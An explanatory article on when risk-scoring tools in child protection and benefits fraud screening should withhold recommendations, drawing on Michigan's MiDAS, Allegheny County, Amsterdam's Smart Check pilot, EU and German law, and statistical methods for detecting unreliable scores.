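# When an AI system should withhold a recommendation in welfare, child protection and benefits fraud decisions

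## What it means for a scoring tool to withhold a recommendation

Agencies that protect children or pay benefits receive more reports and claims than their staff can examine closely, and many use a statistical model to help choose which cases to examine. The model uses the agency's records on a case to produce a risk score, a number that represents the estimated chance of an outcome such as a foster care placement or a fraudulent claim. A caseworker may weigh the score with other information about the case, or the agency may act on it directly by starting a check or stopping a payment.

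A tool's scores are more reliable for some cases than for others. A family that moved to the county last month has almost no local file, and a claimant with three part-time jobs has wage records that fail to match for reasons unrelated to fraud. A designer can build the tool to give no score or recommendation in cases like these. This is withholding, or abstention, and the research literature calls the method selective prediction. Researchers have studied it far more in machine learning and medicine than in welfare offices, where there is little field evidence.

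### A hotline and a benefits office

When a teacher, doctor or neighbor calls a child protection hotline to report a worry about a child, a staff member writes up the call as a referral. A team then decides whether to screen it in, which means the agency investigates, or screen it out, which means the agency closes it without investigating. In some places, software searches government records on the people named in the call and shows the team a risk score from 1 to 20, with 20 the highest risk. The score is advice, so the team can investigate a referral that scores 4 or close one that scores 18. A needless investigation puts officials in a family's home and can frighten the children it is meant to protect, and wrongly closing a referral may leave a child in danger.

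A benefits office handles claims in bulk, and most payments go out without anyone checking the file for fraud. A model picks some claims for a fraud check, in which a member of staff asks for documents or calls an employer, sometimes while the payment is on hold. The model therefore largely determines which claims people look at, unlike at the hotline, where people look at every case with or without a score.

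### Five designs

People use phrases such as "the model abstains" for very different arrangements. Suppose a neighbor reports that a small child has been alone in an apartment all evening. The family moved from another state in the spring, so the county has hardly any records on them.

A team with no scoring tool reads the referral and decides. It has never had scores for any case, so it has formed its habits without them.

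When a tool leaves some cases unscored, the team sees a score on most referrals and an empty field on the others. The team had no scores before the tool was introduced either, but it now expects one, so it may read the blank as a sign of low risk, high risk or broken software. A comparison between teams with scores and teams without them, such as a trial in Colorado, therefore cannot establish how people treat a blank.

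When a scoring tool defers, it gives no recommendation and sends the referral to a named person or team whose job is to decide it, perhaps a senior supervisor with hours set aside for such cases. The agency has to provide staff for this, whereas leaving the recommendation field blank costs nothing to build.

In a blind referral, the model puts a case in the reviewer's ordinary queue, and the agency hides both the score and the model's role in selecting it. A British model for advance payments of benefits works roughly this way. The model still influences who comes under scrutiny, but the hope is that it does not influence what the reviewer concludes.

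The last design, selective friction, still shows the team a score of 14, but with a warning that the family's records are limited and the score may be wrong. This design relies on people discounting a number after they have seen it.

Only the blank field and the deferral withhold a recommendation in the strict sense. When an agency promises as a safeguard that "uncertain cases go to a human", it could mean a deferral, a blind referral or a warning label, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

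### What happens to a case without a score

When a scoring tool withholds a recommendation, the agency still investigates the family or leaves it alone, and still pays the claimant or doesn't. The default outcome is what happens to a case when the tool gives no output, and the effect of a withholding rule depends mostly on that outcome.

At the hotline, withholding a recommendation has a mild effect, because the team decides every referral anyway and loses only one piece of advice. In fraud screening, the office usually pays a claim that the model has not flagged. If the tool withholds a recommendation on a doubtful claim and nobody has arranged for a person to review it, the office has in effect decided to pay. That may well be the right policy, but somebody should choose it knowingly. Other offices could pay only after the model has cleared a claim. A missing score would then stop the payment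 and leave claimants with thin records waiting, even though the designers perhaps meant to protect them from a bad guess.

A table of 100 invented benefit claims shows how much can turn on this. The tool scores 80 of them and withholds on 20.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the claim | 6 | 4 (false positives) | 10 |
| Tool scores the claim and does not flag it | 2 (false negatives) | 68 | 70 |
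| Tool gives no score | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All claims | 12 | 88 | 100 |

A false positive is a case wrongly treated as risky, and a false negative is a risky case wrongly passed over. Coverage is the share of cases the system scores, here 80 percent. Selective error is the error rate among those cases. With four false positives and two false negatives in 80 scored cases, it is 7.5 percent.

If the tool had been forced to score the other 20 claims and got six of them wrong, its error rate over all 100 would have been 12 percent. Withholding lowers the reported rate to 7.5 percent without improving any prediction. Reporting the lower rate is honest if the office handles the 20 hard claims sensibly, but neither coverage nor selective error measures how it handles them. If the office pays all 20, it lets through four more fraudulent claims and makes ten mistakes in total. If it sends all 20 for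 a fraud check, it puts 16 more honest people through one and makes 22 mistakes, compared with 12 if the tool had scored every claim. A check does less harm than an accusation, so the raw count overstates the harm of the second policy. Coverage and selective error would be the same under both policies.

The table also shows how a low error rate can mislead when the outcome is rare. A tool that flagged nobody among the 80 scored claims would be wrong on only eight of them, or 10 percent. The tool in the table flags ten people, and four of them are honest, so the error rate that matters to people who are flagged is 40 percent.

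Calibration means that predicted chances match how often the outcome occurs, so about 30 percent of the cases scored at 30 percent should have the outcome. An agency can check this only across many cases, not for a single family. If the tool gives scores from 1 to 20 instead of percentages, the agency has to work out how often each score preceded the outcome before it can check calibration. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. It is the main argument for hiding a doubtful score instead of printing a caution beside it.

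### MiDAS: treating missing information as proof

For almost two years, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that did nearly the opposite of withholding a recommendation. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went into service in October 2013. It applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and used no machine learning or risk scores. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence," but it shows the effect a default outcome can have.

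According to the court's opinion, MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If she did not answer, the rules required a finding that she had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if she also stated that she had not meant to give false information. The system could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. The claimant had 30 days to appeal the finding. The agency then demanded repayment with penalties, and after that it intercepted tax refunds and garnished wages.

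An unanswered questionnaire is missing data. The person may have moved, or may have stopped checking an online account after finding work. According to the complaint, as the Sixth Circuit summarized it in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS reviewed claims as much as six years old and sent questionnaires to accounts, many of them dormant. MiDAS treated the lack of a reply as proof of intent. A tool built to withhold would have stopped when no reply came, or passed the file to someone who could phone the claimant. The district court noted that the agency's new form made matters worse because it left out the old form's warning that failure to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

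The wage data had a gap of their own. Employers often reported a total for the quarter, while eligibility depended on what a person earned each week. The agency's rules filled the gap by averaging, so that someone who worked for one month and then lost the job appeared to have had wages throughout. The file of one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, has her earning exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. On that basis MiDAS charged her $4,706 in overpaid benefits and $18,824 in penalties. (Cole later signed a consent judgment admitting fraud while in bankruptcy, so her case is evidence of the method and not of her innocence.)

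The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), was 49,910 people accused of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, some of them in more than one case. The Sixth Circuit wrote that the state's Auditor General had reviewed more than 22,000 MiDAS determinations and found that 93 percent did not involve fraud. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the complaint's facts as true, and the review may have been the agency's own. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), put its 2016 review at more than 20,000 computer-decided cases. Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016) that the 93 percent came from only some of the 53,633 cases flagged.

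The completed review covered more cases, and its figure was lower. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and nobody had appealed. This figure is a better measure of the system as a whole, but it is still a poor result for MiDAS.

The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so neither percentage means that the claimants were owed everything they had received. Many of these cases were correct hits for overpayment but false positives for fraud, for which the agency charged penalties of up to four times the overpayment. The percentages also cover only people the system accused. Nobody reviewed the claims it had not flagged, so its false negatives remain unknown.

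Another 22,589 MiDAS cases began with the computer and then went to an investigator. The agency reversed 44 percent of these, compared with 85 percent of the fully automated cases. The district court found that staff made fraud determinations from the same logic trees as the software, so if a claimant had not replied, an examiner who followed the rules could make only one finding. Passing a case to someone who has no power to decide it differently is not deferral in any useful sense. The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start, in which case the gap in reversal rates does not measure what human judgment added. The 44 percent is not good evidence of automation bias either, since staff who are bound by a rule may follow it without believing it.

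The interim report gives a rough idea of what a withholding rule could have achieved. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, about 4,950, the reason was the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor had by then disallowed. A rule against making findings without weekly wages would have stopped those accusations before they went out. It would also have delayed findings that employers' weekly figures later confirmed, but the agency did not report how many.

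A right of appeal did not reliably correct the default outcome. According to *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It did not declare its findings "null and void" and return the money until September 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants like him to sue the state for damages. Federal judges were less receptive once they had evidence rather than allegations to consider. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. It granted two agency supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices were adequate.

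Before MiDAS went live, an outside consultant had proposed a different design. The software would draft a recommended decision and an examiner would review it, but would need a manager's approval to disagree. A person would therefore have reviewed each discrepancy before it led to an accusation, though there would have been some risk of automation bias because agreeing was easier. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later made it unlawful to find fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

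## Deciding which kinds of case the tool should never score

Before an agency sets a threshold for withholding uncertain scores, it can exclude some kinds of case from scoring. Staff can apply such an exclusion from the intake form, and an outsider can check it. Unlike a threshold, it doesn't depend on a measure of how uncertain each score is, so it still works when the model gives a wrong score with high confidence. However, it will also exclude cases that the model would have scored well.

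Any of four grounds can justify excluding a kind of case from scoring: the law already determines the outcome, the law requires a person to decide, the model lacks facts needed to decide the case, or a pilot has shown that the tool adds nothing to what staff already do.

### When the law fixes the outcome

Pennsylvania law divides reports about children into two types. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege physical, sexual or other abuse, and the county must investigate all of them. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals concern a risk of harm, for example from neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and hotline staff may investigate them or screen them out. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a scoring model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool only for GPS referrals. These made up about 82 percent of referrals after the tool's introduction, according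 to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*.

A score on a CPS referral could not change whether the county investigates, but it could still influence the investigator, so showing it carries a small risk and no benefit. Excluding these referrals from scoring also let evaluators use them as a comparison group.

The law usually fixes only one step, however. When it requires a CPS investigator to visit a family, someone still has to decide how soon, and later whether to open a case for services. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large western U.S. county where state rules send some allegations, such as sexual abuse, straight to a formal investigation. The screening team then chooses between a three-day and a five-day deadline for meeting the child. A county that wanted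 a score for that choice would need to justify it separately, because a model that helps decide whether to visit may be useless for deciding how soon.

### When the law reserves the decision to a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by arguing that its software only produces a score and that somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument in a dispute that reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

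A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the individual factors or their weights. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

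In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, on the German court's findings, a bank that receives a poor score refuses the loan in almost all cases. Where a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is therefore an automated decision. Under a narrower reading, OQ would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision and the bank did not know SCHUFA's method.

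The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorizes the decision and protects the person's rights. A welfare agency will usually have to rely on such a law, which must at least give people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the result. According to the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorize automated decisions for fraud monitoring, but these should not concern a child. The preamble is not binding by itself, but it guides interpretation, so a child protection agency would be unwise to ignore it.

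After the SCHUFA ruling, an agency that claims its caseworkers make the decisions should be able to show how often they depart from the score. Close agreement does not prove that they follow the score blindly, because the score may be right. But if they agree with it in 98 cases out of 100 and spend two minutes on each, their signatures do little to support the agency's claim.

The ruling concerned a company that supplies scores to other companies, and the court was partly closing a legal gap between the supplier and the user of a score. That gap doesn't exist when one agency both computes and uses the score, and the dispute will probably be over whether its staff contribute anything to the decision. The court also had no reason to consider whether selection for a fraud check affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. It probably does if the check delays the claimant's rent money,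 but probably not if someone only glances at the file and the claimant never hears about it.

An agency that lets a tool settle easy claims automatically still needs a legal basis for doing so, even if the tool withholds recommendations on doubtful claims and leaves them to staff.

German law has two models for such a basis. The general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Social security has its own rule, section 31a of *SGB X* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), which requires no further statute. It lets an authority fully automate a decision as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, but the authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that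 the automated procedure would not have picked up.

Section 35a excludes certain kinds of decision in advance, while section 31a requires the agency to identify individual cases that need a person. The duty to consider what claimants report would have mattered in Michigan, where MiDAS could ignore a claimant's denial of intent.

The EU's AI Act instead requires providers, under Article 14, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, but it does not name child protection screening. Article 14 does not require a person to make the decision, so a tool that scores every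 claim can comply.

This duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for this group of systems because technical standards and national supervisors were late. Systems already in service on that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. An agency that installs a benefits tool now could therefore run it for more than three years without significantly changing its design before the oversight duty applies, although the GDPR applies from the first day.

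Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires most federal departments to grade each system from I to IV by how severe its effects are and how hard they are to reverse. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers tools that only assess a client as one step towards a decision, so it still applies when a department describes a score as advice. It does not cover child protection, because the provinces run it.

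An agency satisfies any of these rules only on paper if the person who decides must follow the same logic as the software, as in Michigan.

### When the model lacks the facts that matter

Many child protection models predict from past records and don't use the new allegation. If a school nurse reported a burn on the arm of a six-year-old whose family had never come to the county's attention, these models would give the referral a low score, the same one they would give if the nurse had called about a missed dental appointment.

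The model that Haim and Vaithianathan studied is designed not to use the allegation. It estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within 24 months, using 460 items from the county's case management system. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child welfare. Leaving out the allegation is reasonable in one respect, because a caller may be mistaken or malicious and a hotline worker has to interpret the report, whereas the records already exist. But state law requires the screening team to decide whether the child is at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect, and the allegation is often the main evidence for that decision. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that the score does not fully correspond to the legal standard.

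Taken strictly, this objection would rule out scoring any referral, since the model never takes account of the allegation. Haim and Vaithianathan resist that conclusion. Teams have about 15 minutes for each referral. Officials decide on removal later, with many more facts, so a model that predicts removal may indirectly capture some of what is legally relevant. And where the new report adds little to what the county already knows, the record may be a better guide than the team's impression.

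That argument is fair for the fifth report about the same untidy house but much weaker for the burn. A county could therefore keep the tool but stop it from scoring the types of referral in which the allegation would normally settle the matter, such as a visible injury to a young child or a child's own account of abuse. The county would have to test this list of exclusions, because the case for it rests on how the model works and not on field results.

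How much weight staff must give the score also matters. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume that high-scoring referrals deserve investigation and require teams to give reasons when they disagree. This would make staff take the score seriously, but it would also give more weight to a score that leaves out the allegation. In Europe, it would bring the score closer to counting as the decision itself under the SCHUFA ruling.

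Benefit tools can also lack information that a decision depends on, as MiDAS lacked information about intent. An agency could let a model that uses only wage records score claims for overpayment but not for fraud, which depends on intent.

### When a pilot shows no benefit: Smart Check in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each new welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit unannounced, and payment can be late while they do. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model meant to eventually take over the caseworker's initial check, send fewer people to investigators and choose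 them better. The city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

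The city also planned for people to review flagged applications. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the tool in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes three steps after the tool flags an application. One employee checks whether the application merits an investigation, a second investigates, and a third, from another department, decides. The city also planned to give staff training and work instructions to counter automation bias.

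The city tested the model's fairness by comparing how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups. In the first results, from May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men, although it used neither nationality nor gender as an input. The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* records that Rotterdam, by contrast, had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that the French benefits agency had never audited its own model for bias.

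To correct the model, the data team reweighted its training cases. Applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications contained significant errors now counted for less, and those with a Western nationality counted for more. After this, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that the repair could even out the treatment of migrants as a whole and still leave migrant women worse off. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had already asked the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that running an algorithm on every application was disproportionate when only about 3 percent were fraudulent.

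The city went ahead with the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and a caseworker reviewed the same ones. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more applications for investigation, although it was meant to flag fewer. It was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the caseworkers did. Journalists who analyzed the system found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not examined.

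Performance probably dropped partly because the training data came only from people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary incoming applications. Chance may also have contributed. If 3 percent of the pilot's applications were fraudulent, that was fewer than 50 cases. Errors worth investigating are more common than fraud, but in a pilot of this size the results for each group can still vary a lot by chance.

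In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a system with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was more cautious, saying the city could not definitely say that the model was not discriminating. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to the fall of 2024, but the council announcement and the register's end date of September 2023 both point to 2023. The register entry lists the tool as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at picking out applications to investigate, a claim the pilot did not support.

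### The English pilots and a pass mark set in advance

An earlier set of trials in England had a firmer rule for failure. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a research center, reported on models it had developed with four local authorities to predict which children's cases would become more serious. Before looking at the results, the team had decided that a successful model would need an average precision of at least 65 percent. Precision is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome, and average precision summarizes that share across all possible cutoffs for a flag. None of the models reached the minimum. On average they missed four out of five children at risk, and about six in ten of their flags were wrong.

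A minimum standard set in advance guards against the temptation to keep trying one more round. After years of work, almost any result can look promising enough to continue, and the people judging it often built the tool themselves.

An agency should choose the measure of accuracy that fits its decision before it sets a minimum, because the same model could pass a test of ranking and fail badly on precision, which is the share of children flagged as high risk who are later removed from home. Haim and Vaithianathan rate their county's model as good because it scores 76.2 percent on a measure of ranking. This means that if someone picks at random one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 76 times in 100. But in their sample of referrals that went to screening teams, fewer than 2 percent of children were recorded as removed within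 two years, while the model put about 17 percent in its top risk category. Even if every removed child had been in that category, about eight in nine of the children there would not have been removed in that time.

### The case for continuing

When an agency drops a tool, people have to assess the cases instead. After Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, cases went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the tool, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times.

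There is some evidence from child protection that a score can improve on unaided judgment. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, screening by score alone would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did, and Allegheny County lists three studies that found narrower racial gaps after staff began to see scores. This evidence calls for some caution because Vaithianathan helped develop the Allegheny tool. The comparison with staff decisions also favors a model trained on families' records to predict removal, because removal is itself an official decision that those records may influence.

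An agency that scores nobody also has trouble knowing what it loses by being cautious. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development stated in *Official Information Act request* (2026) that it uses no AI models or automated systems to detect benefit fraud. It has no estimate of how much fraud there is or of what automation might save. Its policy may be right, but one would want both figures to defend it.

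De Koning and others on the Smart Check team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. A city could allow this without exposing applicants to the model's mistakes by scoring applications in the background, hiding the scores from everyone handling the applications, and later comparing the scores with what investigators found. This would still use applicants' personal data, and it would not satisfy the Participation Council, which objected to the experiment as such. The city would also learn nothing about applications that caseworkers had approved without investigation unless it investigated a random sample of them, which would mean investigating mostly honest people.

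## Telling an unreliable score from a middling one

After an agency has excluded some kinds of case, it still has to decide which of the remaining scores to withhold. It can't decide by how close a score is to the middle of the range, because a score of 95 percent can be worthless and a 50 percent chance of fraud can be a sound estimate, even though it looks like a sign that the model can't separate fraudulent cases from honest ones.

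Suppose a model gives 200 newly unemployed people a 50 percent chance of still being out of work in a year, and about 100 of them are. The model has estimated the chance correctly, and perhaps nobody could do better, because much depends on which firms hire. Now suppose an employer makes a typing error and reports another worker's wages under a claimant's Social Security number. If a model gives the claimant a 95 percent chance of having been overpaid because of those wages, the score is unreliable even though it is far from the middle.

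Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions*, define the epistemic kind as the part that more data would reduce. In an agency, the distinction also depends on what staff can find out. A model with only county records may correctly estimate a family's chance of another referral at 40 percent, but a caseworker who learns that the grandmother has moved in can make a better estimate. If the caseworker has only the same records and ten minutes, withholding the 40 percent figure only deprives her of a sound estimate.

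Kaiser and colleagues nevertheless favor withholding middling scores as fairer. They argue that an agency should not force people into a category that triggers action when the model's prediction about them is very uncertain, and that a single cut-off treats two nearly identical people differently. The argument is stronger where a score stops a payment than where a team reads it as advice. A band of withheld scores also has edges, so two nearly identical people can still be treated differently.

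### Signals computed from the score

The easiest sign of doubt to check for is a probability close to the cut-off for action. Small errors matter most there, because they can change what the agency does. This check misses any wrong score that is far from the cut-off, including the 95 percent score based on another worker's wages.

A score close to the cut-off may also be far from 50 percent. If an office checks every claim that scores above 15 percent, a claim at 16 percent is close to the cut-off, while a claim at 50 percent is far above it.

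Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For an outcome that either happens, with probability p, or doesn't, the formula is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. At p = 0.95 it is about 0.29 bits. With only two outcomes, entropy ranks cases in the same order as their distance from 50 percent, so it adds no information. It can also mislead the office with the 15 percent cut-off, where a claim at 15 percent is borderline but has an entropy of only 0.61 bits. An entropy rule would withhold a recommendation on the clear case at 50 percent first. Entropy is more useful when a model chooses among three or more outcomes, such as a correct claim, an honest mistake and fraud.

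### Signals from the records

An agency can also check the data behind the score by counting the empty fields, looking at the date of the last wage report and recording whether the software matched the claimant to the right person. These checks catch a family that recently moved to the county and has few records, which may produce a reassuringly low score.

A blank field is ambiguous, however. A family with no child welfare history in the county may never have had contact with such an agency, or may have had a great deal in another state. A designer can test whether the blank matters by filling it with several plausible values. If the score stays on the same side of the cut-off each time, the missing record is no reason to withhold a recommendation.

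The check has to come before the software fills any gaps. After MiDAS had averaged Khadija Cole's quarterly wages, her file had no visible gap. Record checks also miss data that are complete and recent but wrong. In Allegheny County, for example, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, and hotline staff saw wrong scores.

Another check compares a case with the model's training data. The simplest version flags values outside the range of past cases, such as a household of nine adults when the largest before had six. More elaborate versions measure how far a case is from the most similar past cases, which can catch an unusual combination of ordinary values. But with hundreds of inputs, almost every family is unusual in some respect, and a strict setting would withhold half the scores.

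This comparison also misses changes in what the records mean. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who commit fraud may change their methods in response to a detection system. Their new claims may look just like the honest ones in the training data.

### Disagreement between models

Developers can train ten models on slightly different samples of the same past cases. All ten may be equally accurate overall and still give a particular claim very different scores. The models tend to agree when the data include many similar cases and to disagree when there are few. Their disagreement is therefore a sign that they lack data on claims like this one, rather than a sign that the outcome depends on chance.

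Entropy helps to separate an unreliable score from a middling one. The entropy of the ten models' average score, minus the average of their ten separate entropies, is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the models. Here are three invented claims, with entropy in bits.

| Claim | Ten models' scores | Average score | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
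|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | Five at 10%, five at 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C (another worker's wages) | All 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Claims A and B have the same average score, but only B's is unreliable. An agency that sees just the average cannot tell them apart. Claim C has the worst score of the three and shows no disagreement, because all ten models used the same false wage figures.

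### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible outcomes instead of a single answer. Suppose an office knows the outcomes of 999 past claims that it did not use to train the model. For each claim, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave the actual outcome, so a large number means the model gave that outcome a low probability. It sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, say 0.70. For a new claim, it then lists every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

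A claim with a 95 percent chance of overpayment gets a list containing only "overpaid", while a claim at 50 percent gets both "overpaid" and "not overpaid", so the tool withholds its recommendation. If the new claims come from the same mix as the 999 claims, the list will contain the true outcome at least 90 percent of the time on average. The method works with any model and needs no assumption about how the data are distributed.

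In this two-outcome example, the tool withholds exactly the scores between 30 and 70 percent. The procedure sets the width of the band from evidence, which is better than a manager setting it by intuition, but it is still a band around the middle. More elaborate versions of the procedure can widen the list in response to other signals, such as disagreement between models.

The 90 percent is also an average over all claims, including those with both outcomes on the list, which can never be wrong. If half the claims get both outcomes, all the errors fall on the other half, and the tool could be wrong on 20 percent of those. When fraud is rare, a tool can meet the 90 percent target by listing only "honest" for every claimant. An office can set the limit separately for fraudulent and honest claims, but it then needs to set aside a good number of confirmed frauds.

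### A reject option on German job-seeker records

Kaiser and colleagues used the records of German job seekers to test a rule for withholding recommendations. The records came from a 2 percent random sample of the country's administrative labor market data, which covers jobs, unemployment and benefits. They trained their models on 86,692 spells of unemployment from 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells from 2016. The models predicted, at the start of a spell, whether it would last more than a year. About 13 percent of the 2016 spells did.

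One of the two models estimated the chance of long-term unemployment directly, by logistic regression. The other estimated how long unemployment would last and how much that length might vary, then calculated the chance that it would exceed 12 months. The duration model's predictions were less certain for people without German citizenship, which affects whose scores a rule would withhold.

Their decision rule, the reject option, has one setting, δ (delta). With δ at 0.3, the system classifies anyone whose estimated risk is below 30 percent as not at risk and anyone above 70 percent as at risk, and passes everyone in between to a caseworker. With δ at 0.5, it classifies everyone.

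Kaiser and colleagues varied δ and plotted accuracy against the share of people the system still classified, rather than choosing a share of cases to reject. Accuracy among those classified rose as the share fell, but the researchers gave no error rate for any particular share.

Much of the gain in accuracy may come from keeping the easy, low-risk cases. Long-term unemployment was uncommon, so a system that never predicted it would have been right in about 87 percent of the 2016 spells. Both models were poor at recognizing people who wouldn't find work within a year but good at recognizing those who would. Identifying those people could still be useful to an employment office that wants its caseworkers to spend their time on everyone else.

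No caseworker decided the rejected cases, so the experiment cannot show whether the whole system would make fewer mistakes. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), an earlier study of the same kind of records by Kern, Bach and colleagues, reports that the German employment agency relied on caseworkers' own estimates and hardly used statistical profiling. Leitão and colleagues relay a warning from earlier research that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases that are hardest for it. If so, it may be better to give people cases where the model is more certain but they know more.

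The German rule also withholds only middling scores. Kaiser and colleagues deliberately focused on chance in the outcome, and they did not test whether a rule could identify scores based on sparse or false records.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

All of these methods depend on past outcomes, but the cases whose outcomes agencies observe aren't a random sample, a problem known as selective labels. In benefits, an office usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigated it, so a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check can't be trained on applications that caseworkers approved without investigating.

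In child protection, the agency's response can also change the outcome. Suppose a county received 100 referrals with similar records. It investigated 80 of them and gave the families help, and eight of those children later came to harm. It closed the other 20, and eight of those children also came to harm. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the risk at 16 percent, which matches the records. But the hotline team wants to know the risk if it closes the next such referral, and the best estimate of that is 40 percent, the rate among the closed cases. A team that relied on the 16 percent might close the cases in which an investigation would help most. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes this error, in which a model rates families as low-risk because they responded well to help.

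The two standard corrections are to train the model only on referrals that the county closed, or to give each closed referral a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being closed. In the example that chance is 20 percent, so each closed referral counts five times to represent the investigated ones as well.

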